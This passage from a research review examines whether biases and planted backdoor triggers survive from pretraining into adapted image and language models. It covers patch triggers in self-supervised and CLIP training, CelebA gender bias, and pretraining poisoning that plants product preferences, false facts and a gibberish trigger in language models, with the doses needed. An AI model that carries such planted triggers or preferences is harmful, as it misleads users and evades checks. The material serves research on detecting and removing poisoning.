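Full fine-tuning can relearn the missing features from the downstream images, but researchers with small datasets rely on pretraining to supply those features. Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune their encoders, so their results don't show how much data relearning would take.

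The attack success rate can miss suppression entirely because it excludes images that the model already gets wrong. To detect suppression, an experimenter has to compare the model's ordinary accuracy with a control model's.

### A trigger on unlabelled photographs

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tested whether a trigger planted in unlabelled pretraining data can steer a model's later predictions. They took a 100-class subset of ImageNet and pasted a coloured patch, 50 pixels wide, onto half the photographs of one category, such as Rottweilers. This changed about 650 images, or 0.5% of the set. After pretraining, they trained a linear classifier on clean, labelled photographs, using either 1% of the training set (roughly 1,300 images) or 10% (roughly 13,000).

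They then added the patch to about 5,000 validation images and counted false positives, the images from other categories that the classifier assigned to the target category. Unlike the attack success rate for the yellow square, this count shows whether the adapted model still links the trigger to its original category. The table gives averages over ten category-patch pairs.

| Pretraining method | Control, 1% labels | Planted, 1% labels | Control, 10% labels | Planted, 10% labels |
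|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 19 | 606 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 17 | 1,872 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 14 | 1,491 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 48 | 46 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 35 | 32 |

MoCo v2 is a contrastive method, which makes the representations of two altered copies of an image similar and pushes those of other images away. BYOL and MSF also make the copies' representations similar, but they don't push other images away. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the order of an image's shuffled pieces, and RotNet trains one to work out the angle of a rotated image, both without comparing copies.

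The planted encoders were about as accurate as the controls on ordinary photographs. With BYOL and 1% of the labels, for example, the planted model scored 61.6% and the control 60.0%. The patch therefore steered predictions without visibly suppressing other features, probably because 99.5% of the photographs lacked the patch and the encoder had to match them by their contents. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, planted random bits in every image.

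Using ten times as many clean labels didn't weaken the association, which agrees with the prediction from linear models that the amount of feature-absent data matters little. False positives rose by 30% to 80% for the three methods that compare copies. This may be because the classifier improved. Patched images lie close to the target category in plots of the representations, so a classifier that recognises the category more reliably may also accept more patched images.

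The averages combine categories with very different results. With BYOL and 1% of the labels, there were 289 false positives for vacuum cleaners and 3,682 for gas masks. Each category had its own patch, so the results don't show whether the category or the patch caused the difference.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether the patch has to appear in both copies of a photograph. When they trained MoCo v2 with the patch in only one copy of each patched photograph, the average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, not far above the control's 23. This supports their explanation that the encoder learns to detect the patch because it looks nearly the same in both copies, and then associates it with the category it always appears with.

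Jigsaw and RotNet fit this explanation, but they also learned weaker features. Even with 10% of the labels, their accuracy was only 36% and 40%, compared with 62% for MoCo v2. For masked autoencoders, which Saha and colleagues fine-tuned in full, false positives rose only from 13 to 82.

Saha and colleagues found that transfer increased with the number of triggers in the pretraining data. When they patched every photograph of the target category, 1% of the dataset, MoCo v2's false positives rose to 1,683. When they patched 0.05% of the dataset, or about 65 photographs, false positives were almost as low as in the control. Salman and colleagues found no consistent increase with the yellow square, but even 10% of ImageNet's dog pictures amounts to some 15,000 squares. Transfer may rise with the number of triggers while the encoder is learning to detect them and then level off, which would explain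 both results.

Patches that predict no category can also lower accuracy. When Saha and colleagues put one on a random 5% of the photographs, accuracy on patched test images averaged 41.7%, compared with 46.6% for the control. One of the five random patches caused most of that drop. Saha and colleagues describe the drop as much smaller than in the targeted attack, which is true of the runs where every target photograph was patched and accuracy fell to 31.8%. But the 650 targeted patches lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by about as much as the random ones.

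On the full ImageNet, they added patches to images of ten kinds of cat, as Salman and colleagues had added squares to images of dog breeds. The three most common wrong predictions were Egyptian cat (1,538 errors), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561). An encoder can therefore link a trigger to a general concept without seeing a label for that concept.

Saha and colleagues largely removed the planted association by training a new network to reproduce the original encoder's similarities between clean, unlabelled images. With a quarter of the dataset, this cut false positives from 1,683 to 38 and lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%. Using only 5% of the dataset mainly reduced accuracy, which fell to 32.1%, while false positives remained low at 54.

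### Triggers in captioned images

Image-caption pretraining pairs each image with a caption instead of a second copy of the image. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, pasted a small patch onto some of the images in a set of three million and gave those images captions that mentioned a target class. With 300 patched images, or 0.01% of the set, the patch made the model choose the target class about half the time in zero-shot classification. In this task, the model compares an image with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest, without further training.

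They also found that the trigger could work in zero-shot classification but fail with a linear classifier trained on the same encoder, and they did not establish why. The descriptions may act like a last layer kept from pretraining, which links the patch directly to the target class. A new linear classifier would discard that link. Replacing the last layer seemed to have a similar effect in the experiments with label-coding boxes.

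### Freezing or training the encoder

*Secure Transfer Learning* points out that many users lack the memory and computing power to train a whole encoder, so they train only the last few layers. To find out what they lose by doing this, an experimenter would train a new last layer on the same clean images twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable. *CleanCLIP* (2023) comes close to this experiment. It takes CLIP-type models with planted features and adapts them in several ways, always on data without the trigger.

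The models learned from three million captioned images, 1,500 of which had a trigger. In one version, the experimenters put the trigger on random images and replaced their captions with ones about bananas. In another, they put it on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, which is closer to an accidental correlation. The percentages below are the share of non-banana images with the trigger that the adapted model classified as bananas.

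| Second round of training | Captions replaced | Captions kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 99.9% | 83.6% |
| Matching images with captions | 99.8% | 70.1% |
| Matching altered copies of images, and of texts | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Both kinds of matching | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Classifying labelled images | 0% | 0.2% |

The encoder's weights could change in every row except the first, yet the outcomes range from almost full transfer to none, so letting the encoder change is evidently not enough to prevent transfer. Clean image-caption pairs don't contradict the link between trigger and banana, and training on them changes a model little if it already matches them well. Training only to match altered copies removed the link, but it also reduced zero-shot accuracy from about 19% to 13%, because the model lost part of the connection between images and captions.

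Classification removed the trigger with 50,000 labelled images, half as many examples as the matching runs used. But its learning rate was ten times the rate for matching, and Lubana and colleagues found that larger rates remove more of a planted cue. Classification also no longer compares images with descriptions, which might weaken the trigger even with a frozen encoder. The encoder did change, though, since triggered images no longer formed a separate cluster in plots of its representations after this training.

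The number of triggers in the pretraining data made little difference after adaptation to classification. With 75, 300 or 1,500 triggers, at most 0.15% of triggered images were classified as bananas. After both kinds of matching, in runs that gave more weight to the altered copies, the share rose with the number of triggers, from 2.4% to 3.7% to 7.7%. Whether a higher prevalence in pretraining leaves more bias can therefore depend on the kind of adaptation.

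More clean data may weaken a trigger further when fine-tuning can change the encoder. *Context is the Key* (2024) fine-tuned an attacked vision transformer on 1%, 10% or 100% of the available data and found that larger amounts weakened the trigger more, but the larger sets may also have involved more weight updates.

Recent attacks show that a trigger can also survive training of the encoder. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 94% after three passes through 30,000 clean images. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning can weaken or erase a trigger, and presents one designed to become active afterwards. Attackers optimise such triggers to last, so these results probably overstate how well an accidental correlation would survive the same training.

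## Correlations created by choosing which photographs enter the training set

Researchers can also plant a correlation without drawing anything on the pictures. They choose photographs from a large annotated collection so that a natural feature, such as a person in the scene or the gender of a face, predicts the label. For the control model, they choose photographs from the same collection so that the feature doesn't predict the label.

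Choosing photographs is closer to how biases arise by accident than adding a yellow square is, but it gives the experimenters less control, because each photograph adds everything in it to the dataset. For example, dogs photographed with people may be outdoors or on a lead more often than dogs photographed alone, and a network could learn those features along with the people. The test has the same problem because it compares pictures with people to different pictures without them.

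### Dogs with people and cats without

Salman and colleagues took photographs of cats and dogs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Their biased upstream set had 1,000 cats without people and 1,000 dogs with people, and the control set had 1,000 of each without people. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set, then adapted both networks to new photographs of 485 cats and 485 dogs, all without people.

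After adaptation, the network pretrained on the biased set was still highly sensitive to people in the test pictures, whether its features were frozen or fully fine-tuned. The yellow square may have caused errors simply by disrupting the network's predictions, but that explanation is less plausible for people, who are common in photographs and rarely hide the animal.

The people were a perfect cue, since a network could classify all 2,000 upstream pictures correctly without using the animals. When every upstream picture had a box that encoded the label, fine-tuning made Lubana and colleagues' networks rely on other features. But the bias towards people survived fine-tuning, perhaps because people are not much easier to recognise than dogs, so the network learned something about both. The fine-tuning was also short, with about 100 weight updates (25 passes through 970 pictures in batches of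 256).

### Old men and young women

For their other experiment, Salman and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits annotated with attributes such as age, gender and hair colour. Both the upstream and downstream tasks were to tell old faces from young ones. Each set below has 10,000 faces.

| Set | Young men | Young women | Old men | Old women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, biased | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
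| Upstream, control | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Downstream, women only | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Downstream, 80% women | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Downstream, even mix | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

In the biased set, 80% of the men are old and 80% of the women are young, so gender predicts age less reliably than the presence of people predicted dogs. But the network pretrained on this set was still more sensitive to gender than the control after being adapted to each of the three downstream sets, whether its features were frozen or it was fully fine-tuned. Whether a network did better on men or on women varied with the share of each in the downstream data.

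The paper describes one chart in the main text as showing adaptation to equal numbers of men and women, but in the appendix it describes the downstream set as 80% women. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the appendix also includes results for the even mix. In both sets, half of the men and half of the women are old, so gender does not predict age, which is the kind of balance that matters here.

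The women-only set is different because gender never varies in it. Training on such data can correct the errors on women without correcting those on men. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear model labels a face old if its score is above 0, and that gender adds 0.6 to a man's score and subtracts 0.6 from a woman's. Training on the women-only set can cancel the −0.6 by shrinking the weight on gender or by raising the constant that the model adds to every score. Under squared loss, the weight falls by 0.3 and the constant rises by 0.3, so a woman's score shifts by −0.3 + 0.3 = 0. A man's still shifts by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and a test on women would not reveal this. The same thing could happen with the dogs, since training can correct a network that predicts "cat" whenever no person is present by raising the score for "dog" in every picture.

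Salman and colleagues measure reliance on gender as the difference in accuracy between men and women. This difference must be computed separately for old and young faces, because a biased network misclassifies young men and old women, and these errors could cancel if the age groups were combined.

### A gender classifier as the starting point

Wang and Russakovsky planted gender more directly, by training a ResNet-50 from scratch to label CelebA faces as men or women. They then used this "gendered" network as the biased starting point for other tasks. The network had learned to detect gender but not to associate it with, for example, bags under the eyes. Any such association after adaptation must have come at least partly from the downstream data, with the upstream training making it easier to learn.

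They chose the downstream tasks from the 39 attributes that CelebA annotates besides gender, dropping any that were very rare or very common, were labeled inconsistently, or look different on men and women. Of the remaining 14, they used three (hats, bangs and chubby faces) as tasks for the control networks, which left 11. For each of the 11, they trained every layer of the network on 1,024 faces and measured how much more often it wrongly assigned the attribute to one gender than to the other.

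The gendered start led to no more bias than the most biased control for seven of the eleven attributes, but it led to more for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags.

The gendered start was the most biased of the four starts for four of the 11 attributes, which is weak evidence of transfer. If it were no different from the three controls, it would still be the most biased about a quarter of the time, or for 2.75 of the 11 attributes on average. If the attributes are treated as independent, four or more such cases would occur by chance 29% of the time. The size of the gap for eyebags, and its persistence over a range of dataset sizes, are therefore stronger evidence of transfer than the count.

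### Downstream correlation and salience

Wang and Russakovsky next asked what distinguishes attributes that inherit bias from those that don't. One candidate was the downstream correlation level, the share of women among faces with the attribute. The other was salience, which measures how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute.

To measure salience, they build a training set in which gender and the attribute always go together. For example, half the faces might be women with eyebags and the other half men without. A network trained on these faces can use either feature to tell the two halves apart. They then test it on equal numbers of all four combinations and calculate how well its scores separate women from men and faces with eyebags from faces without. Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen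 negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the two AUCs gives the salience. They repeat the procedure with the eyebags on the men instead.

The value is positive when gender is easier to learn than the attribute, as with a slightly open mouth, and negative when the attribute is easier to learn, as with eyeglasses.

They measured each of the 11 attributes at its natural correlation level and again in a subset where that level was 80%, which gave 22 observations. A regression that allowed for differences between attributes estimated an effect of 2.19 for correlation level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 3.85) and 1.30 for salience (0.27 to 2.34). Starting from a biased model therefore mattered more when gender was a useful cue in the downstream data and when the attribute was hard to see.

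The direction of these effects is more informative than their size. The upper end of each interval is more than seven times the lower end. Each attribute also has the same salience in both of its observations, so the salience estimate depends on only 11 distinct values.

The effect of the downstream correlation level agrees with the theory of Anguita and colleagues, in which an upstream feature influences the adapted model if it also helps explain the downstream labels. Wang and Russakovsky used the same gendered network throughout and varied only the downstream data, so they did not test whether a stronger upstream correlation transfers more.

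### How much downstream data it takes

The same paper has the clearest evidence on data size. Wang and Russakovsky adapted the gendered network, a control and an untrained network to sets of faces that doubled in size from 16 to 8,192, and then to the full set of about 130,000. They show the results for earrings and eyebags.

With few faces, the gendered start usually led to more bias than the control. The difference disappeared at around 512 faces for earrings and around 4,096 for eyebags. This order agrees with the regression, since earrings are more salient than eyebags and have a lower correlation level.

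Earrings were among the four attributes that seemed to inherit bias at 1,024 faces, but in this test the difference had already disappeared by 512. One reason may be that the first test uses the most biased control, while this one uses the most accurate. Earrings also had the smallest relative gap of the four attributes.

With the full set, all three networks, including the one that started untrained, end up with the same accuracy and bias because they have all learned whatever correlation the downstream data contain. A larger dataset makes the choice of starting point irrelevant, but the adapted model can still rely on gender.

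The amount of data can matter here because every downstream face shows a gender and so gives the network some evidence about whether gender predicts the attribute. Photographs without people provide no such evidence. More faces probably also meant more weight updates, so the experiment may mix the effects of more data and longer training.

An experiment with COCO shows that more downstream data can even increase the difference between networks that were pretrained differently. Wang and Russakovsky pretrained one network to recognise gender and another to recognise outdoor parks. They created a strongly skewed downstream set by fitting a simple model to guess a person's gender from the objects in a picture, then keeping the half of the pictures on which it did best. They then measured how much each adapted network exaggerated the correlations in its training data. The gap between the two networks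 was larger with 10,000 pictures than with 1,000. They suspect that the data were so skewed that using gender still helped the network.

Another version of the experiment made the objects harder to recognise by blurring them instead of selecting skewed pictures. In that version, the gap between the starting points shrank with more data, as it had on CelebA. The amount of data needed to remove an inherited bias therefore depends on the kind of data, and no amount may suffice if the data favour the bias strongly enough.

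### Changing who is in the downstream data

Wang and Russakovsky argue that a researcher can correct much of an inherited bias by changing the composition of the downstream data. Their main example uses eyebags and a network pretrained with MoCo, a contrastive method. The test set has equal numbers of men and women, but women make up 20% of the people with eyebags. Wang and Russakovsky keep this test set fixed and vary how strongly eyebags correlate with gender in the 1,024 training faces.

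| Women among training faces with eyebags | False-positive gap, new photographs | AUC | False-positive gap, reweighting | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.46 | 0.88 | −0.45 | 0.892 |
| 30% | −0.27 | 0.88 | −0.34 | 0.886 |
| 40% | −0.05 | 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.86 |

At the original level of 20%, the network wrongly detects eyebags on men 46 percentage points more often than on women. Raising the level to 30% cuts this gap by about 40% with no visible loss in AUC, and raising it to 40% cuts the gap by almost 90%.

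If half of the 1,024 training faces have eyebags, each step of ten percentage points means replacing about 100 photographs. About 50 women with eyebags replace men with eyebags, and about 50 men without eyebags replace women without them. This is far less work than changing a pretraining set, but someone has to know each person's gender and find the new photographs.

Reweighting the existing photographs requires no new ones, but it reduces the gap less, by about 60% at a level of 40%. This is probably because it gives more influence to the same few women with eyebags instead of showing the network new examples. With only 128 faces, larger changes to the composition were necessary.

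The small drop in AUC at 40% may not mean that the network has become worse at recognising eyebags. In the test set, men are much more likely to have eyebags than women, so using gender helps a network somewhat in predicting eyebags, and its AUC can fall if it stops using gender.

A more serious limitation of the example as a test of bias transfer is that it uses an ordinary pretrained network with no matched control. Part of the initial 46-point gap must come from the downstream data, which are strongly biased, but the experiment does not show how much. It shows that changing the data reduces the total bias, which is what a practitioner needs to know, but not that it removes the inherited part. Testing that would require repeating the experiment from the gendered and control starting points and checking whether the two converge.

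The results for objects in COCO were less regular. For chairs, a network pretrained on photographs of places had an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of −0.024. Raising the share of women in the training pictures with chairs from 20% to 40% reduced the gap to −0.002 and left the AUC unchanged. The gap started at only about two percentage points, so there was much less bias to remove than with eyebags.

Wang and Russakovsky do use matched starts in a related experiment on under-representation, in which pretraining leaves out one kind of example. For instance, they treat "light hair" as a class made up of blond and brown hair, and pretrain one network to recognise only blond hair and another to recognise only brown. They then adapt both to the whole class and compare them on brown hair. Over 12 such pairs of attributes, the network that had missed the subgroup in pretraining had an AUC on it 0.124 lower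 than the other network's after adaptation to 128 faces, but only 0.036 lower after 1,024.

When the subgroup left out of pretraining made up 10% of the positive downstream examples, raising its share to 30% was enough to match the other network in 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 faces and in 8 with 1,024. In the remaining pairs, this moderate change to the data did not make up for the omission.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest balancing more than one attribute at once. They edit a small number of CelebA portraits to change each person's hair colour, and keep both versions. Gender, age and all other visible attributes are then distributed identically among blond and non-blond people, even if nobody has annotated them. A small set may be enough because the pretrained model has already learned to handle varied faces. On the original, biased portraits, a pretrained CLIP model was hardly more robust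 than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had found the same with tinted photographs.

### Why the two papers disagree

Wang and Russakovsky conclude that downstream data can overwrite an inherited bias, while Salman and colleagues found that a bias can survive even balanced data. Wang and Russakovsky think the results probably differ because Salman and colleagues froze most of the network. Balanced data neutralised the yellow square only when every layer could change, which fits this explanation. But Salman and colleagues report in their appendix that the association between age and gender survived full fine-tuning too. The experiments also differ in other ways.

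| | Cats and dogs | Age | Eyebags and ten other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Salman and colleagues | Salman and colleagues | Wang and Russakovsky |
| Upstream task | Same as downstream | Same as downstream | Recognising gender |
| Downstream images | 970 | 10,000 | 1,024 in the main test |
| Planted feature downstream | Absent | Constant or balanced | Present, often correlated with the label |
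| Measure | Accuracy with and without people | Accuracy on men and women | False positives for men and women |
| Comparison | One matched control | One matched control | Most biased of three controls |
| More bias than the control after full fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, on all three downstream sets | For 4 of 11 attributes |

Whether the feature appears in the downstream data explains part of the disagreement. The cat and dog photographs contained no people, and the women-only face set contained no men, so neither set had examples that contradicted the association the network had already learned. But this can't explain why the bias survived on the balanced face set, where half of the men were young.

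Data size alone would lead us to expect less transfer in the age experiment than in the eyebags experiment. Salman and colleagues adapted their age networks to 10,000 faces, more than twice as many as it took to eliminate the difference between starting networks in the eyebags experiment. Ramos and colleagues summarise Wang and Russakovsky as finding that bias transfers only if the downstream data are scarce or biased. The balanced age sets were neither by the standards of these experiments, yet the bias still transferred.

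The task seems to me the wrong kind of explanation to rule out.

The disagreement is probably due mainly to what the networks learned in pretraining. In the age experiment, the upstream labels taught the network to treat signs of gender as signs of age, and the downstream task was age again. The gendered network had never learned to associate eyebags with men, so there was no such association to undo. Wang and Russakovsky also excluded attributes that look different on men and women, giving youth as an example. They therefore left out age, the task on which Salman and colleagues found a persistent bias and probably one of the hardest to separate from gender.

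*SWiFT* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It tries to correct medical-image models that have already learned a strong spurious correlation. Full fine-tuning on balanced or reweighted data gave inconsistent results. Retraining only the last layer generally left less bias, but sometimes made the model inaccurate. The paper's explanation is that a new last layer works only if the earlier layers represent the useful features well and keep them separate from the biased ones.

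The papers also set different thresholds for calling a bias inherited. Salman and colleagues count any consistent excess over one matched control, while Wang and Russakovsky require the gendered start to exceed the worst of three controls. A small remaining bias could therefore count as transfer in one paper but not in the other. Because Salman and colleagues report their results in charts, it is hard to say how much of the disagreement would disappear with a common measure.

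Training time may also contribute. The age networks were trained for about 200 weight updates at a fixed peak learning rate, whereas Wang and Russakovsky tried five learning rates and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. Since larger learning rates removed more of the reliance on label-coding boxes, longer training or a higher learning rate might also have weakened the link between age and gender.

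### Moving a face model to another attribute

More recent work, including *BiasFlow*, tests what happens when a network trained on faces with correlated attributes has to learn a different attribute. *BiasFlow* takes networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where few men are blond, freezes them, and reuses them to recognise smiles.

In the first round of training, some networks had an added penalty that pulled together the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. The new last layers all learned from the same data, so any effect of the penalty on the results for smiles must come from the frozen layers. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four groups formed by gender and smiling, and the accuracy of a linear classifier at detecting an open mouth from the frozen features. Every row except ordinary training is a published method for reducing bias.

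| First round of training | Smiling, worst group: without → with penalty | Open mouth: without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.2% → 76.9% | 74.7% → 75.4% |
| GroupDRO | 74.0% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 73.9% |
| DFR | 72.7% → 73.5% | 73.2% → 65.7% |
| LfF | 71.0% → 70.2% | 68.2% → 62.9% |
| JTT | 71.3% → 68.0% | 74.3% → 69.6% |
| DebiAN | 72.9% → 69.5% | 74.3% → 61.2% |

With ordinary training, the penalty also reduced the gap between the best and worst groups from 10.4 to 6.5 percentage points. This suggests that part of the original gap came from the first round of training, although the downstream data were biased too and may account for much of the rest.

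The penalty helped in three cases and hurt in three. The last column suggests a reason, which *BiasFlow* does not test. The two kinds of network that gained most kept nearly all their information about the mouth, which is useful for recognising smiles, while the three that did worse had lost several points. Removing gender from a representation can evidently remove other information too. The results for LfF and DebiAN varied widely between runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

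Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *FairSplit* but divide the representation in two. During training, one part learns to carry information about gender and the other learns to avoid it. The last layer receives only the second part. They report a competitive balance between accuracy and fairness on standard benchmarks.

They also prove a bound that suggests how such a correction could carry over to a new task. For a linear last layer, the gap between the average scores of any two groups is at most

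c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC,

where B is the largest weight in the layer, K the number of classes, d the number of dimensions it can use, and c a constant that depends on the sizes of the groups. HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the representation and gender. The bound does not depend on what the classes are, so it also covers a new layer for a new attribute, provided that the representation stays fixed and the faces come from the same population. It limits differences in average scores, not in error rates. If women in the dataset really do smile more often than men, even a perfect classifier will give them higher average scores.

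A correction of this kind may not last if every layer can change. In another test using hair colour, *BiasFlow* trained the networks further on the original, biased faces. Without the penalty, their accuracy on the worst group started between 43.9% and 86.3%. After 30 more passes with every layer trainable, all six were between 40.9% and 46.9%. The biased downstream data had overwritten the earlier corrections, much as less biased data can overwrite an inherited bias.

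Freezing helped the network that combined GroupDRO with the penalty, which started at 88.0%. With a new last layer trained on the biased faces and all other layers frozen, it scored 64.1%, compared with 44.4% when every layer could change. GroupDRO without the penalty scored 40.7% with the same layers frozen.

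## Planted text and altered language models

Language models go through the same two rounds of training as the face networks, but experimenters can plant a wider range of things in text than in pictures. They can plant a meaningless string that serves as a trigger, much like the yellow square. They can also plant a claim, such as that one brand of printer is better than another, which needs no trigger because it can affect the model's answer to anyone who asks about printers.

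Pretraining a language model is expensive, so several researchers have studied bias transfer indirectly. They alter a pretrained model before fine-tuning it, train it further on chosen texts, or compare pretrained models. Researchers can determine what the pretraining data caused only by changing that data.

### Altering a model before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, changed the weights of RoBERTa, a model that has learned to fill in missing words, to alter its social biases. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier, without planting anything in the pretraining data. If biases transfer, a classifier built on the altered model should have different biases from one built on the original.

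One classifier had to name a person's occupation, out of 28, from an online biography without pronouns. Steed and colleagues measured its bias for each occupation as

share of she/her biographies classified correctly / share of he/him biographies classified correctly.

The other classifier's task was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They measured how often it flagged harmless comments that mentioned an identity term such as "gay" or "Muslim", relative to how often it flagged harmless comments overall.

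To measure bias before fine-tuning, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". For the identity terms, they checked how negative the model's words were when it completed a sentence about a person from each group.

They altered the model by adding random noise to its word representations, by replacing all its weights with random ones, and by applying a published method for reducing bias. That method finds directions v₁ to vₖ along which the representations carry the bias, and replaces each representation h with

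h − γ[(h·v₁)v₁ + … + (h·vₖ)vₖ].

With γ = 1, nothing remains along these directions. Steed and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50, which exaggerate or reverse the bias.

The biography classifier's bias hardly changed. At every value of γ, it was still about 1.3 times as likely to classify a surgeon correctly from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. The extreme values are weak evidence, because γ = 50 multiplies the component along each direction by −49, and later layers can still use it. But the bias also remained at γ = 1, which removes the component.

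Even a RoBERTa trained from random weights, without pretraining, developed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations as the ordinary classifier, with a correlation of 0.93. For the comments, the correlation was 0.64, and the typical bias fell somewhat, although the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. Correlation ignores overall size, so it would still be 1 if every gap had halved.

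A regression gave similar results. For the biographies, an upstream change as large as the one the method achieved for nurses was associated with a 0.5% change in the downstream ratio, while a 10% rise in the prevalence of she/her biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% change. For the comments, a typical difference in upstream sentiment was associated with a 3.7% rise in false alarms, and a 10% rise in toxic mentions of a term with a 6.3% rise.

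The fine-tuning data were biased enough to produce the pattern by themselves, so removing the bias from pretraining could make little difference even if that bias would also have been sufficient. A small difference therefore doesn't show that pretraining contributes nothing. To separate the two causes, an experimenter has to remove the bias from the fine-tuning data.

Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, which made those data feature-absent. The classifier's biases then had almost no correlation with the original ones without pretraining (0.09), but the correlation was still 0.93 with pretraining. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic although no fine-tuning example contained it, presumably because people often use the word as an insult in web text.

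This part of the paper is closest to a planting experiment, and it fits the prediction that data without the feature leave an upstream association in place. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the control lacked all pretraining, not just one association. Even with the full fine-tuning data, the control was only 67.4% accurate on comments, compared with 94.3% for the pretrained model.

Rebalancing the data did not help much either. Steed and colleagues equalised the numbers of she/her and he/him biographies within each occupation, but the pretrained classifier's biases still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. In the image experiments, by contrast, changing the mix of faces had removed most of the eyebag bias. The biography classifier never saw the pronouns, so it must have relied on other words that differ between men's and women's biographies, and rebalancing does not remove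 those words.

### A later stage of partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued to pretrain RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early text generator, before fine-tuning them. They used six collections of about equal size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text, each from news sites and from the forum Reddit. They used only established media sources to test whether text that is not openly hateful can still lead to unfair classifiers. To avoid creating hateful models, they also removed text that a classifier flagged as potentially hateful.

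They measured each model's political leaning with a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. RoBERTa received each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree" in the blank. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a large shift towards liberal answers, but most other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64.

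They then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same data and settings for all five. The classifiers performed about equally well overall, but differed in how well they recognised hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular media sources, even though the fine-tuning sets had about 20,000 to 130,000 labelled examples.

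Comparing the left-leaning and right-leaning versions with each other is cleaner than comparing either with the original RoBERTa, which had less training. But the two collections of political text differ in topics, vocabulary and writers as well as in opinion, so the result shows that the choice of text affects downstream results without identifying which associations the models picked up. The partisan text may also have had more influence than it would have had in the original pretraining data, because RoBERTa was trained on it last before fine-tuning.

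Feng and colleagues' result is compatible with the small upstream effect that Steed and colleagues found. Steed and colleagues measured how much of a particular gap an upstream change explains, while Feng and colleagues tested whether classifiers behave differently at all when their upstream text differs. Upstream text could easily change which group a classifier serves worst without explaining most of its bias.

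### Preferences that need no trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted documents at random positions in pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch, using the design of the open model OLMo and 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. They also trained control models without the planted documents.

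All models then received the same post-training in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to imitate example conversations, and preference training raised the probability of better answers relative to worse ones. None of this data was chosen with the planted text in mind, just as a company would choose its post-training data without knowing what is in its web data.

For the experiment without a trigger, Zhang and colleagues wrote comparisons for 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. In each planted conversation, a user asks for a comparison and the assistant gives the answer the experimenters chose, such as recommending Citroën over Renault or claiming that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. The experimenters chose the favoured product at random and always chose the false answer for facts. They planted 40 of the 50 questions for each pair and kept the other 10 for testing.

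For each test question, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to two prepared answers and counted a success if

P(answer favouring the planted choice) > P(answer favouring the alternative).

The favoured products are chosen at random, so a control model that has seen no planted text should still prefer them in about half the pairs. Only successes above the control's rate count as transfer.

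After both stages of post-training, models with 0.1% planted text still favoured the planted answers more often than the controls did, for both products and facts. In one example, the 7-billion-weight model replied that Texas is slightly smaller than California and made up areas for both. The planted conversations imitated the formats of five other chat models, because an outsider would not know which format post-training would use, and the effect still carried over to the new format.

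Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with accidental bias. The measure treats a preference of 51 to 49 the same as one of 99 to 1, so it may record a change that users would rarely notice in written answers. The planted text was also very repetitive. It consisted of 4,000 different conversations (100 pairs with 40 questions each) and made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. If a conversation averages 50 tokens, each would have to appear about 500 times. Ordinary web text repeats an opinion in more varied words and mixes it with opposing opinions.

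### How much planted text it takes

Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of planted text only for a different behaviour, in which a trigger string makes the model reply with gibberish. With 0.1% planted text, the models still replied with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger after post-training. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from the controls, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

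| Share of planted text | Planted tokens | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Strong effect |
| 0.01% | 10 million | About as strong as at 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |

As the amount of planted text increases, the effect rises steeply at first and then levels off. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% made little difference, similar to the lack of a prevalence trend for yellow squares. An experimenter who tested only those two amounts would conclude that prevalence doesn't matter.

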